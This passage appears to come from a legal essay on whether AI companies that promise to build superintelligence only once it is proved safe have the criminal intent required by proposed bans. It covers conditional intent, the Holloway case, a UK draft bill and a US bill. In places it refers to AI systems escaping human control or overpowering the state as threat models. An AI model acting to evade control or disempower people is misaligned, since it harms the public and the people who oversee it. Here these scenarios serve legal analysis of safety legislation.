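Even when the harm is loss of control, the exception doesn't protect every company that might claim it. A company fails the third step if it requires proof of safety only before release, because it could lose control of the system during testing. A company also fails if it would drop its condition when a rival came close, because it plans, in that event, to build something that may be uncontrollable.

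A published promise would therefore not be enough to avoid a ban, because the exception depends on the condition the company's leaders would actually follow. However, the Department of Justice accepted that the government must always prove the required intent beyond reasonable doubt, so jurors unsure whether a company would really wait for proof of safety would presumably have to acquit.

### Whether danger has to be part of the crime

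In the examples about consent and ownership, unlike the developer's case, the act is no longer the crime in question once the condition is met. Rape by definition requires the absence of consent, and larceny by definition involves someone else's property. A man who will have sex only with consent does not intend rape in any ordinary sense, and a court could reach that conclusion without section 2.02(6).

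Under the model offence, by contrast, a company that builds a superintelligence after proving it safe has still produced the result named in the statute. A prosecutor could therefore argue that the exception covers only conditions that take the planned act outside the definition of the crime, and that a safety condition does not do this.

Suppose that after a poisoning scare, a town makes it a crime to enter the reservoir grounds with the purpose of putting any substance in the water. An engineer climbs the fence to look for a leak. He intends to add a tracer dye, but only if a laboratory phones to confirm that the dye is harmless. His plan fits the wording of the offence, but nobody will be poisoned. He is guilty on the prosecutor's reading of the exception, but not if the exception also covers conditions that remove the reason for the law.

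The wording of the Code favours the engineer. Section 2.02(6) calls the purpose that the prosecution must prove an "element", but its exception refers to a "harm or evil". If the drafters had meant the exception to cover only conditions that negate an element of the intended crime, they could have used "element" again. Elsewhere, in the text reprinted by Open Casebook, the Code separates elements connected with the harm from those that concern only matters such as jurisdiction. The carjacking statute has a jurisdictional element, which requires that the car has at some point moved in interstate or foreign commerce. This brings the case within federal power but has nothing to do with why carjacking is wrong. The Code therefore distinguishes the harm a law is meant to prevent from the full set of elements that define the crime.

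The history of the section favours the prosecutor. Its drafters described it as "a statement and rationalization of the present law", so they probably did not think they were creating a new defence. Their example and the one from LaFave and Scott both involve conditions that take the act outside the definition of the crime. A court could accept the developer's argument without contradicting the Code, but it would be going further than either example.

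### Choosing a description of the harm

Even a court willing to look past the wording to the harm the law is meant to prevent has to describe that harm, and lawyers can describe it narrowly or broadly. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia faced this problem in *United States v. Anderson* (1997), another carjacking case that the Department of Justice quoted. The judges considered three descriptions of what Congress wanted to prevent: the theft of cars, threats of death or serious injury to obtain them, and actual death or serious injury. They concluded that the driver's surrender negated none of these, so they didn't have to choose. The verdict on a conditional developer would depend on which description the court chose.

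Some descriptions of the harm a law is meant to prevent are plainly too broad. A thief might say that larceny law exists to prevent hardship and that he steals only from people too rich to be harmed by the loss. No court would acquit him, because the law protects owners whether or not they suffer. A prosecutor would likewise argue that the model offence forbids creating superintelligence whether or not the system turns out to be dangerous. But if courts always described the harm as whatever the statute forbids, the exception would cover only cases where the defendant wasn't planning the crime anyway.

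Scalia wrote in *Holloway* that a statute pursues its goals "by the means specified", and that limits on those means are as much part of its purpose as the goals. This helps the prosecution. Legislators who fear losing control of superintelligence may ban all of it because they doubt that anyone can reliably tell the safe kind from the dangerous kind. The blanket ban is then their chosen means, and an exception for safe systems would undo it. Speed limits also apply to a driver who would speed only on an empty road. The legislature might give a developer's proof of safety no legal effect, however sincerely anyone relies on it, just as the criminal law gives none to a child's consent.

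The developer has a good argument if the legislature objected to the danger of superintelligence. Detailed opening findings about that danger would suggest this, as would a provision ending the ban once scientists agree that superintelligence can be built safely. A permanent ban with no exceptions would suggest that the legislature objected to superintelligence itself. Real bills differ on this. If a statute's text and history left serious doubt about what the legislature meant to forbid, the rule of lenity would favour the developer.

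A court might also describe the harm in a way that falls between the two, such as exposing the public to a danger that only the developer has assessed. A safety proof checked by an independent regulator would remove that harm, but the developer's own proof would not.

### Harms that a proof of control would leave in place

Proving that people can control a superintelligence does not settle who will control it. A company with sole control might gain power that no government could check, and it might have built the system without the public's consent. Misuse and geopolitical instability, two of the risks that worry Scher and colleagues, would also remain. A controllable system could make misuse easier because it would do what its owner told it to. Instability could start before anyone had built a superintelligence, if a government believed that a company in a rival country was close to succeeding.

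Hawaii's burglar, by waiting until the building is empty, removes the danger to its occupants but not the theft, so he is still guilty. If legislators banned superintelligence to prevent loss of control, misuse and the concentration of power, a promise to build only a controllable system would address only loss of control and would therefore fail the test.

The defence can reply that the only relevant harms are those the particular law was meant to prevent. Consensual sex may wreck a marriage, but the law of rape does not exist to protect marriages, so a court deciding whether a man intended rape would ignore his adultery. By the same reasoning, if the legislature passed the law only because it feared losing control of a superintelligence, the fact that a controllable one could make one company too powerful would not affect the verdict.

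That reply assumes the legislature feared only one harm, but the public debate about superintelligence has raised several. A cautious developer could widen its condition by promising to build only with proof that it can control the system, safeguards against misuse and the approval of an elected parliament. The wider condition would negate more of the possible harms. It would also make the company look less like it plans to build and more like it is waiting for permission.

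### When the developer is wrong about safety

So far this section has assumed that the proof of safety is sound. But people act on what they believe, even when they are wrong. A man who will keep an umbrella only if it is his own will keep his neighbour's if he mistakes it for his. She loses her umbrella, although he never intended to deprive her of it. Where an offence requires purpose, a mistake of fact like this is generally a defence if it means the person lacked that purpose.

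The same focus on belief can count against a defendant. In a passage that the Department of Justice quoted, LaFave and Scott argued that someone who tries to commit a crime is guilty of attempt even if facts unknown to him made success impossible, because his state of mind is the same as that of a person who succeeds.

Suppose a court has accepted that the harm is loss of control. A developer sincerely believes its safety proof, builds a superintelligence, and loses control of it because the proof contained an error. The developer never had the purpose of creating an uncontrollable system, so it is not guilty of a crime that requires that purpose. If the harm is instead the existence of superintelligence, the error is irrelevant, just as a thief's mistake about the value of a painting is. Only a mistake about whether the system was a superintelligence could help the developer.

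A prosecutor would argue that the legislature cannot have meant to excuse a developer that wrongly believed its system was safe, because it would be odd for a law against catastrophe to acquit the company that caused one. Someone who takes another person's umbrella by mistake can return it, but a loss of control over superintelligence might be permanent. The defence could answer that legislatures deal with careless mistakes through other offences, such as recklessly creating an uncontrollable system, which would apply to a company that ignored serious doubts about its proof of safety. That answer is reasonable where such an offence exists. If the only offence requires purpose, a developer that made an honest but disastrous mistake would have committed no crime under the ban.

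It also matters whether the developer promises to build the system "only if it is safe" or "only once it is proved safe", because the second condition depends on evidence of safety rather than on safety itself. The man with the umbrella might decide to keep it only if a cloakroom attendant says it is his. If the attendant is guessing, the condition can be met and the neighbour still lose her umbrella. A safety condition that depends on a test or certificate negates the harm only as far as that test or certificate is reliable.

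Safety, unlike ownership, is also a matter of degree. Suppose the company's auditors will certify a system when they put the chance of losing control at 1% or less. The condition can then be met while the harm remains possible. The company knows about that risk and has accepted it, so it is not mistaken. On a strict reading of section 2.02(6), the condition has reduced the harm without negating it, and the exception does not apply. A more lenient judge might say that no technology is free of risk and treat a small enough chance as none. Someone would then have to decide how small the chance must be when the possible harm is human extinction, and the consent and umbrella examples do not help with that decision.

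## The case that no intention to build exists yet

Both arguments so far assume that the conditional developer intends to build something, but a defence lawyer could challenge that. Suppose a woman tells her brother that she will sell their late mother's house only if the roof is rotten. That rules out selling a house with a sound roof, but it doesn't commit her to selling if the surveyor finds rot. Her brother would therefore be wrong to tell an estate agent that she intends to sell.

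The defence can argue that "I will if" does not mean "I intend to", so a law that mentions only intent or purpose does not cover people whose plans depend on a condition. Justice Scalia made this argument about language in *Holloway*. A factual argument helps a developer more: some people who state a condition have not yet made up their minds.

### Trips, bonuses and funerals

Scalia dissented from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision to uphold Holloway's convictions. In his view, the word "intent" no more includes conditional intent than the word "lion" includes sea lions. He thought the majority first went wrong by dividing intent into conditional and unconditional kinds and asking which of them Congress meant. One could just as easily add feigned intent as a third kind, he wrote, yet nobody supposes that the word "intent" alone covers it.

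Scalia then considered how people talk. If he has firmly decided to spend Christmas in Louisiana, he can accurately say that he intends to go, although an act of God might stop him, because everyone takes such remote contingencies for granted. If the trip depends on his usual end-of-year bonus, which he hopes for and will probably get, "intend" is less precise but tolerable. But if a friend is seriously ill, he would not say that he intends to go to the friend's funeral next week without adding "if he dies". Scalia argued that a carjacker who hopes to get the keys without a struggle similarly has an "intent to kill if resisted", not a plain intent to kill.

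The funeral example does not fit the conditional developer, which wants its condition to be met. Scalia drew this distinction in a footnote responding to the government's citation of *Anello* and *Dworken*. He said the drug dealers in those cases had set a different kind of condition, since they could hardly have wanted the drugs to be bad. A developer that hopes for a proof of safety resembles the dealers, so a judge who agreed with the whole dissent could still find that the developer intends to build.

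Whether the company intends to build would then depend largely on how likely it thinks the proof is. The bonus in Scalia's example was reasonably likely, and he gave no example of a condition that the speaker hopes for but does not expect. In ordinary speech, a novelist who would buy a vineyard if her book sold a million copies does not seem to intend to buy one. By that standard, a company that expects a proof within three years intends to build, and a company that puts the chance at 1% does not, even if both would start work on the day the proof arrived. The odds therefore help to decide whether "intend" is the right word, whereas Judge Posner, in the case of the careful arsonist, used them only as evidence of whether a plan was real. Awkwardly, the developer most optimistic about safety research would be the easiest to convict, and its optimistic forecasts to investors would be evidence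 against it.

Scalia also worried that jurors, who already find it hard to work out what a defendant intended, would find it far harder to work out what he would have done in an event he hoped to avoid and may never have thought about. English law reformers have had a similar worry. In *Saik*, the money-laundering case, Baroness Hale suggested in dissent that jurors might ask what the defendant would have done if someone had told him the money was the proceeds of crime. The Law Commission, which officially reviews English law, objected that almost any defendant could claim he would have walked away, and that prosecutors would struggle to disprove it.

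A developer has at least thought about its condition and published it. But jurors would have to predict how its board, perhaps with new members, would respond to a proof of safety that nobody has seen yet. If they couldn't, they would have reason to doubt that the developer had a settled plan.

### Doubt, and who gets the benefit of it

The dissent helps a developer most on the rule of lenity. Scalia thought the carjacking statute was clear in Holloway's favour, but added that any ambiguity should also have been resolved in his favour. He cited U.S. Supreme Court cases in which the rule had protected people who were plainly guilty of something, in answer to the government's view that it is mainly for people who might otherwise look innocent. In one, a man had wounded two federal officers with a single shotgun blast, and the Court counted one assault. In another, the defendant had transported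 two women for prostitution on the same trip, and the Court counted one offence.

A developer's lawyer could argue from Scalia's remark that it is tolerable to say a person "intends" to take a trip that depends on a bonus. If careful speakers only tolerate the word there, a statute that uses it without qualification leaves some doubt about whether it covers such a plan, and the doubt should help the accused. But seven justices disagreed with Scalia, and they would resolve doubt in the accused's favour only where a court had tried everything else and would be left guessing at what Congress meant. The model offence also refers to purpose, and a company that spends heavily for years to reach a result will find it hard to deny that the result is its purpose.

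Finally, Scalia predicted that prosecutors would use the threat of conditional-intent charges to frighten defendants into pleading guilty. An AI company might be especially vulnerable to this pressure, since an indictment alone could drive away its lenders and staff long before a jury considered what its directors intended.

Justice Thomas dissented separately. He agreed that the statute could not include conditional intent, but for a different reason. He accepted that some authority supported the majority, but not enough to show a well-established tradition. Without one, he would not presume that Congress knew of the idea when it passed the carjacking law. That argument is much weaker for a new federal ban on superintelligence, because Congress would pass it more than 25 years after the Supreme Court ruled on conditional intent in *Holloway*.

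State law is less settled. Scalia observed that only a minority of jurisdictions had addressed whether a conditional intent is enough. He cited decisions from Mississippi and Alabama that went against the idea, and the North Carolina and Ohio cases that Stevens acknowledged. In a state whose courts and legislature have not addressed the question, a developer could still make Thomas's argument.

### Thieves who look first

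English courts once took a more generous view than Scalia's and refused to find intent even in people who hoped their condition would be met. In *R v Easom* (1971), a man in a cinema picked up a handbag, rummaged through it, and put it back without taking anything. A jury convicted him of theft. According to Digestible Notes' student guide *Theft and Robbery cases*, the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction because he had intended to steal only if he found something worth stealing, and a conditional intention was not enough. The court took the same approach in *R v Husseyn* (1977). Campbell's *Conditional intention* (1982) notes that there seems to have been something worth stealing in *Husseyn*, so the result did not depend on the condition being unmet.

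That reasoning would give the conditional developer a strong defence, because the developer is still searching for a design safe enough to build and will build nothing if it finds none. But the same reasoning would protect most pickpockets, who don't know whether a pocket holds anything worth stealing until they reach into it.

The judges soon retreated from *Husseyn*. In *Attorney General's References (Nos 1 and 2 of 1979)*, they followed the Court of Appeal's recent burglary decision in *R v Walkington* (1979) and interpreted *Husseyn* narrowly. Campbell calls the resulting rule the "unspecific indictment doctrine". If a charge alleges that a man intended to steal a particular pair of gloves from a bag, he can reply that he would have taken them only if they were good. If the charge alleges that he intended to steal from the bag, that reply fails, because he did mean to take whatever was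 worth having. Courts applied the doctrine to several crimes that involve an intention to steal, although for theft itself Campbell found only remarks that were not necessary to the decision. Child adds, in *Understanding Ulterior Mens Rea*, that Parliament also helped prosecutors in 1981 by criminalising impossible attempts, so that a person can now be guilty of attempted theft even if the bag was empty.

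Under a superintelligence ban, the strength of this defence depends on how prosecutors describe what the company is trying to build. If they allege that it meant to create one particular system, such as the design its engineers are now testing, the company can reply that it would build that design only if the tests went well and might well abandon it. That reply does not help if they allege that the company meant to create a superintelligence of whatever design proved safe. The model offence is general in this way, since it names no system.

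The developer still has one argument against the comparison with thieves. A man who opens a bag intending to take anything valuable has nothing left to decide when he finds a full purse, but a company that receives a proof of safety may still have to decide whether it wants a superintelligence at all.

Later English law gives the developer little more. The Law Commission's *Conspiracy and Attempts* (2009) treats a conditional intention to commit a crime as simply an intention to commit it, and the Commission thought that this was already the law. (The government accepted the report's recommendations but will not implement them, so on conspiracy the courts still have the 1977 Act and *Saik*.)

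The Commission recognised that some conditions contradict the crime itself. A man who joins a robbery on the understanding that nobody will use or threaten violence does not intend to rob, because robbery requires one or the other, though he may be guilty of conspiring to steal. But a man who will import drugs only if nobody uses violence still intends to import them, since importing drugs doesn't require violence. The developers' safety condition looks more like the importer's, because danger is not an element of the model offence.

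Lawyers and judges whom the Law Commission consulted on other kinds of condition generally thought that juries should decide, as a question of fact, whether a condition was so onerous, extreme or absurd that no true intention remained. Under that test, a company might have no intention to build superintelligence if its directors privately think that nobody could ever prove it safe, but a company with a safety team and a timetable would still have one.

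### What an intention with an "if" in it amounts to

An intention can change what an act is. Yaffe's *Conditional Intent and Mens Rea* gives the example of lying, which differs from telling an untruth because of what the speaker intends. So it matters what people have in mind when they would do something only on a condition, and philosophers have disagreed about what that is.

The American philosopher Donald Davidson, in his essay "Intending" (1978), held that many intentions that look conditional are in fact unconditional. In a passage that Child quotes in *Understanding Ulterior Mens Rea*, he wrote that the existence of such an intention is "conditioned by my beliefs", while the intention itself contains no condition. For example, a gardener intends to plant beans on Saturday because he believes that the frosts are over. He would not intend this if he expected another frost, but his belief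 about the weather only explains why he has the intention and is not part of what he intends.

A company might be like the gardener. If its directors are convinced that a proof of safety is coming, they may simply intend to build, and the words "only once it is proved safe" express a belief that supports the plan. If they are unsure, the condition may be part of what they intend, just as a gardener who doesn't know whether there will be frost may resolve to plant if there is none. Davidson's remark explains why the confident gardener has an ordinary intention, but it doesn't settle whether the uncertain one has the intention that a statute requires.

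Campbell shows that an intention can have many conditions and still be strong, contrary to the common defence argument that a company with many conditions cannot be very committed. He imagines resolving to visit Disneyland if somebody offers him a well-paid temporary job in California, he has no family ties to keep him at home, he has the time, and it is not too far away. The conditions are many and remote, but if they were all met, little would dissuade him from going. An unconditional intention can also be weak, as when a man intends to clear out his garage this weekend but drops the idea when a friend telephones. A developer with six separate safety tests may be entirely resolved to build once a design passes them.

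Campbell also distinguishes intending not to do something from having no intention either way, which English speakers conflate. "I do not intend to go" usually means the first but can mean the second. A chief executive who says "We do not intend to build superintelligence until somebody proves it safe" might mean either. Neither meaning shows a purpose to build, but they call for different evidence. Someone who has resolved not to build can point to the resolution, whereas someone with no intention has to show that the question is still open.

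Child, in *Understanding Ulterior Mens Rea*, says that the intention must be settled and genuine. People who have made a decision usually know they can revisit it, and they may second-guess it a little. But if a person is seriously considering the alternatives, this suggests that they have not yet decided and so lack the intention.

The Law Commission requires less for an intention. It describes one as no more than a provisional conclusion about what to do, possibly quite a weak one, which stands unless the person reconsiders. On this account, a board that has provisionally decided to build if the safety research succeeds already intends to build, even if the directors expect to review the decision. On both accounts, a board that has reached no conclusion has no intention to build. They differ over how tentative a conclusion can be and still count as an intention.

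### Conditions in the plan and reasons to stop

Alexander and Kessler's *Mens Rea and Inchoate Crimes* distinguishes conditions that form part of a person's plan from circumstances that would in fact make the person stop. A burglar may plan to enter a house only if the owners' car is gone. He would also turn back if he found a baby alone in the kitchen, although he has never considered that possibility. Only the car's absence is a condition of his plan, and he intends to burgle the house even though finding a baby would stop him.

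For a developer, bankruptcy or a mass resignation of engineers would usually be a circumstance of the second sort, so pointing to it shows nothing about what the directors have decided. The safety condition is in the plan, so a court has to look at what the plan provides for when the condition is met. If the company is to build at that point, it has a conditional intention to build. If the plan provides for a meeting at which the directors will consider whether to build, the company so far intends only to hold the meeting.

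A company's written policy may differ from the plan it is following. In *Understanding Ulterior Mens Rea*, Child considers a killer who acts before he is sure of his victim's identity, though knowing it might have changed what he did. His intention to kill was not conditional on the identity, because he acted without waiting to find out. Similarly, a company that starts the training run for a superintelligence before it has proof of safety has not made its decision to build conditional on that proof, even if its policy requires it.

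Alexander and Kessler make the more radical argument that purpose is the wrong test for inchoate crimes. Child groups them with writers who would, in effect, abolish mental elements that depend on what a person means to do later. To see why someone might want to, suppose two developers train identical models on identical chips and run the same risk of creating something they cannot control. Only the first company's directors have decided what they will do with a safety proof ten years from now. Under the model offence, only that company can be guilty, though the two are equally dangerous today. A law aimed at the present danger would make guilt depend on whether the developers were reckless about it.

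A purpose requirement still has some merit. People who have decided to do something are more likely to do it, and to find ways round obstacles, than people who have not. A recklessness test would also require the jury to decide how large the risk was and whether anything justified it, questions on which even AI specialists disagree. In any case, the complaint is one for legislators, because a judge would have to apply the model offence's mental element as it stands.

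### Three companies with the same promise

Imagine three companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, which have all announced that they will build superintelligence only once it is proved safe.

Alder's directors have resolved to begin the training run when outside auditors certify the design, and they have reserved the data centre. Birch's directors have agreed to meet when the certificate arrives and vote on whether to build. Two of them think no private company should own such a system. Cedar makes medical software. Its directors have never discussed a plan to build superintelligence, but they once rejected a proposal to rule it out permanently, and their research group has skills that would be useful if the company changed direction.

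Alder intends to build. It wants the certificate and expects to get it, so on Scalia's account of ordinary speech it is at least tolerable to say it intends to build. The Law Commission would call its resolution an intention with little hesitation. Alder cannot claim to be undecided, though it can still argue that its condition removes the harm the ban is meant to prevent.

If Alder judged safety for itself instead of relying on auditors, its lawyers might also argue that it had no true intention to build before it made that judgment. In *O'Hadhmaill* (1996), members of the IRA made bombs during a ceasefire, intending to use them if the ceasefire ended, and the Court of Appeal found that this was enough for conspiracy. The Law Commission reports that Smith and Hogan's textbook on criminal law questioned the decision, because whether the ceasefire had ended might depend so heavily on the bombers'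 own later judgment that they had no true intention beforehand. Deciding whether superintelligence has been "proved safe" takes even more judgment than deciding whether a ceasefire is over.

The Commission thought the case rightly decided. Two robbers who agree to go ahead if "the coast is clear" have still agreed to rob the bank, even if one means that there are no guards in sight and the other means only that the police are not lying in wait. The textbook's argument would also, strangely, give a developer that trusted only itself a better defence than one that had handed the decision to an independent auditor.

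Birch's directors, by contrast, have put off deciding whether to build a superintelligence. The Law Commission gives the similar example of someone who says that whether he agrees to rob the bank depends on how he feels when he wakes up on the day. He is too uncertain to have formed the intention yet. Posner drew much the same line in *Podolsky* between agreeing to commit arson and agreeing to negotiate about it. Birch's safety research is meant to find out whether anyone could build a superintelligence safely. Because Birch has not decided to use the answer, the research does not have the purpose of creating one. A ban on preparatory research could still apply to it, because such a ban would not depend on that decision.

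It is easier still to argue that Cedar has no intention to build. Cedar is keeping the option open, which only means it hasn't decided against building, and most companies have never decided against many things they don't intend to do. The cocaine user in Scalia's example, who might resell in an emergency, was in roughly the same position, and Scalia thought it absurd to call him a dealer.

Cedar's risk comes from its ordinary work. Suppose its engineers suspect that their next diagnostic model might turn out to be superintelligent, and they are willing to train it even if it does. Baroness Hale argued in *Saik* that people who agree to go ahead "even if" a circumstance that would make their act criminal turns out to exist intend that circumstance. According to the Law Commission, the academic lawyers John Smith and Glanville Williams both thought this kind of conditional intention might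 really be recklessness. Under the Model Penal Code's definition of purpose, Smith and Williams are right about this case, and Cedar would be at most reckless, which is not enough for the model offence.

So the argument that no intention exists yet protects Birch and Cedar but not Alder. Nobody could have learned this from the companies' public statements, because all three made the same promise. A prosecutor would need the minutes, and would also look for conduct that contradicted them. If Birch had signed a contract for a data centre that was useful only for a superintelligence, or tied its executives' bonuses to finishing one, jurors might conclude that the vote was a formality. Campbell observes that the law does not seem to give special weight to an accused person's own description of his intention when framing a charge. Minutes that a lawyer drafted to record that nobody has decided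 anything deserve no special weight either.

Birch's protection could also end without anyone noticing. Directors who begin by wanting to know whether superintelligence can be safe may, after several years and a great deal of money, all come to assume that they will build it if it can be safe. They would then have the purpose, even without a vote, and any AI development they carried out from then on would be an offence. Their earlier work would not become criminal in hindsight, because the intention has to accompany the act. Child makes this point in *Understanding Ulterior Mens Rea* with the example of a man who plans to kill someone and later causes the death by accident. Prosecutors would therefore have to show roughly when the directors formed the intention.

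## How the proposed bans treat a developer who promises safety

The model offence has one act and one state of mind. The proposed bans are broader. They cover companies that set out to build superintelligence, companies that take reckless risks, engineers who automate AI research and, in the American bill, developers of systems that show certain warning signs. A safety promise that defeats one charge may be no help against another charge for the same work.

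Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, presented the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill to the UK Parliament on 8 September 2026, and Sanders and Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in Washington on 23 September. Neither bill provides for an end to its ban on superintelligence, but two proposals from late 2025 do: the Future of Life Institute's statement and the international agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted.

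### What a system "can" do to the British state

The British bill began with the campaign group ControlAI, whose *UK ASI Draft Bill* credits the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg with helping to write it. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) reports that the group had released the bill's text by the day before Sobel presented it. ControlAI had a 42-section draft ready by about May. The definition of superintelligence in the bill as introduced, quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, differs from that draft by one word, "capability" instead of "capabilities". The offences may have changed more. The draft contained errors, such as citing section 13(7) in the penalty for an offence that is actually in section 13(9).

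Section 3 of the draft defines an artificial superintelligence system as an AI system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it can overpower, evade or undermine the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition doesn't mention the system's intelligence, so a program that outperformed every living mathematician but could not interfere with any of those bodies would fall outside it.

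The section 3 offence therefore includes danger as an element, which the model offence does not, and this helps some conditional developers. English law has no general rule like the Model Penal Code's exception for conditions that negate the harm. But under the Law Commission's reasoning about the robber who rules out violence, a company resolved to build only a system incapable of seriously damaging national security does not intend to build what section 3 describes.

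A company might prove that its system cannot break into military networks or manipulate officials, which would put the system outside the definition. But few developers mean that by "safe". More likely, the company would prove that the system has these abilities but will never misuse them. A defence lawyer could argue that a system certain to behave well cannot damage anybody's security. The prosecutor would answer that the system is still able to do so, and the definition supports this argument because it refers to capabilities.

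A company might instead prove that its system will do only what the company tells it to. That is an even weaker defence, because the company could tell the system to attack the police. The dangerous skills listed elsewhere in the bill must be ones that an AI system can exercise "independently", meaning without meaningful human direction. Section 3 omits that word, so a system that could harm the state on its owner's orders appears to count. The ban also binds the Crown, which suggests that the drafters did not think a superintelligence would be harmless under the government's control.

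Sobel has described a different danger. He told Parliament that superintelligence would be a rogue power "under no one's command", and he wrote in PoliticsHome that nobody would control a system built with anything resembling today's methods. A developer with a method unlike today's could argue that Parliament had not been worried about its system. But English courts use parliamentary speeches to interpret a statute only in limited circumstances, and section 3 covers more than loss of control.

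### Activities "designed to" develop it

Section 7(1)(a) of ControlAI's draft makes it an offence to engage intentionally in activities "designed to develop, or facilitate the development of" such a system. Companies train large models intentionally, so the argument in court would be about what "designed" means. It might refer to the goal of the people in charge, or to the purpose an expert would infer from the equipment and code. Since an individual could go to prison for life, a court would probably adopt the first meaning.

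Alder, whose directors have resolved to build once outside auditors certify the design, would then fall under the ban if the certified system could still overpower the state. Its resolution is a conditional intention, which English law generally treats as an intention. Birch, whose directors have put off the decision, could deny having any such intention. Its research might help somebody else build a superintelligence, but that is not the purpose of the research.

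Section 7(2) takes away much of Birch's protection. It treats two kinds of work as designed to facilitate superintelligence, whatever the company's longer-term plans. One is work designed to produce a material improvement in an "ASI precursor skill". The Home Secretary would have to put four skills on the list:

- breaking into computer systems
- manipulating people into serious harm
- acquiring money or credit on a scale that could buy staff and infrastructure
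- developing high-risk technology, such as biological weapons

Suppose Birch trains a model to find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks on its own, and plans to sell the model to security firms. Birch's promise about superintelligence would not be a defense to the charge, because Birch has attached no condition to this aim. A jury would not have to predict what the directors will decide when a safety proof arrives, because the relevant intention concerns the model they are training now.

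The other kind of work is automated AI research, which also has an offence of its own in section 14.

### Barring a defence and proving the crime

The drafters evidently expected developers to cite their safety policies as a defence. Under section 7(3), a person charged with intentional development cannot defend themselves by showing that the work followed a code of practice, "self-regulatory commitment" or other arrangement that was not required by law and whose stated aim was to prevent, limit or mitigate the risk. Nor is it a defence that the work was an adjunct to research for other purposes.

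The prosecution must still prove that the activities were designed to develop or facilitate a superintelligence, because a defence matters only once there is a case to answer. A law against carrying a knife in order to injure someone might add that membership of a cookery club is no defence. A club member who set out to stab his neighbour could not then rely on his membership. But to convict any member, the jury would still have to be sure that he carried the knife to injure someone, and his membership might explain why he had it.

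A safety policy can be used as an excuse or as evidence against the charge. If Alder admits that it set out to build a superintelligence and says that its policy made this acceptable, it is offering the excuse that section 7(3) rules out. If Birch produces the same policy, along with its minutes, to show that its directors had not decided to build anything, it is disputing the prosecution's case. A prosecutor might object that this would let companies rely on the policy indirectly, but the section would still stop every company that had decided to build from using good governance as a defence.

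The exclusion covers only arrangements that the law does not require. If Parliament later made a safety procedure compulsory, section 7(3) would not prevent a company from relying on it. But the company would still need a separate rule making compliance a defence, and the draft contains none.

### Recklessness and the wrong kind of precaution

Section 7(1)(b) of ControlAI's draft also makes it an offence to act with "reckless disregard" of the risk of developing a superintelligence or facilitating its development. Cedar, the medical software company, could therefore be guilty if it trained a diagnostic model that its engineers suspected might turn out to be superintelligent.

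Section 8's test is harsher than the Model Penal Code's, which requires conscious disregard of a risk. Section 8 would also cover someone who failed to give the risk due consideration when a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would have. That standard is closer to negligence. The court would presume that the risk was substantial if the work led to a material improvement in a precursor skill, or was materially connected with one.

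A recklessness standard also covers some honest mistakes about safety that a ban based only on purpose would excuse. If a company trusted a faulty proof, jurors could ask under section 8 whether a reasonable developer would have trusted it. They might still acquit the company if no competent auditor would have caught the error.

Only some precautions would count in the company's favour. The Home Secretary would have to prescribe a basic set, including filtering dangerous material out of training data and ensuring that training doesn't reward the precursor skills. Breaking those rules in a way connected with the risk would establish recklessness, unless there was evidence to the contrary. The court would also consider any extra precautions the company took, except those meant to manage the risks of a superintelligence rather than prevent its development.

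Halting a training run when a model becomes too good at hacking counts as a precaution, but building a sealed laboratory and a reliable off switch does not, because both are meant for controlling a superintelligence once it exists. The conditional developer's promise includes both kinds of measure. The developer's refusal to build without proof of safety should count, provided it can tell when a model is getting close to superintelligence, but its research on the proof probably should not, because the proof is meant to make a finished superintelligence acceptable.

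### When safety research is itself an offence

Under section 14, a person would commit an offence by intentionally doing work that meets the official description of an "ASI precursor accelerant", a goal that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or feasible. The prosecution would not have to prove that anyone wanted a superintelligence. The Home Secretary would have to include automated AI research in the description. This means trying to enable AI systems to do a substantial part of AI research with "material autonomy", so that the systems determine or influence the aims or methods without a person approving them before each important stage.

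The draft's ban on automated research could make the safety condition self-defeating. Suppose the conditional developer decides that human researchers will never prove a superintelligence safe in time, and trains a model to do the work. The model chooses which hypotheses to pursue, designs tests for other models and revises those tests based on the results. The draft counts work on evaluation methods and the testing of AI systems as automated research, with no exception for safety research, so the company may have committed a crime in trying to satisfy its own condition. It could avoid this by having a person approve each stage, but the work would go more slowly.

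The penalties are the same as for setting out to build a superintelligence. An individual could receive a life sentence, and a company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Anyone partly responsible for a company's offence, including an employee, is treated as having committed it. An employee has a defence only if he can show that he did not intend to take part in activities that "would or might" amount to an offence, could not reasonably have known he was doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. The word "might" would make this defence harder to establish for an engineer whose employer has announced that it hopes to build superintelligence one day.

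A developer's safety promise can matter at sentencing. Section 17(4)(c) requires a judge sentencing someone for developing, deploying or operating a superintelligence to consider any steps the offender took to prevent, limit or mitigate the risk. The sealed laboratory that did not help the developer at trial could therefore shorten the prison term, as a good motive might.

The judge must also order the forfeiture of any models, data and equipment relevant to the offence, and then their destruction unless investigators need them. The draft makes no exception for a model that has been proved safe. It has no expiry date, and no minister can license anyone to build a superintelligence. Unless Parliament repealed the law, a developer could build lawfully only by designing a system too limited to fall within section 3.

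### The American bill

The American sponsors changed their definition shortly before unveiling the bill. In Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, superintelligence included any system able to "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, and any system that somebody could easily modify to do so. In their release of 23 September, which appears in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the system must exceed human performance "across most domains". Both versions also cover any system capable enough to disempower humanity.

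A company that hopes only to equal human experts would therefore have had the forbidden aim on 3 September but not on 23 September, unless its system could also disempower humanity. The release does not mention easy modification. This would matter to a developer that keeps its system safe by restricting it, since somebody might quickly remove the restrictions. The release may have left this out only for brevity. The Los Angeles Times report describes a system able to "plan and execute" humanity's destruction or disempowerment, wording from the earlier summary that the release also omits.

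A system meets the definition if it satisfies either part, which weakens the conditional developer's position. The first part requires only superior performance, while the second, like section 3 of the British draft, concerns danger. A superintelligence proved incapable of harming anyone would therefore still be illegal if it outperformed people in most domains.

According to the release in the Orlando Advocate, no person or entity may develop or deploy superintelligence, and anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the rules faces punishment. Individuals could receive up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. The sponsors compare the prison term with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

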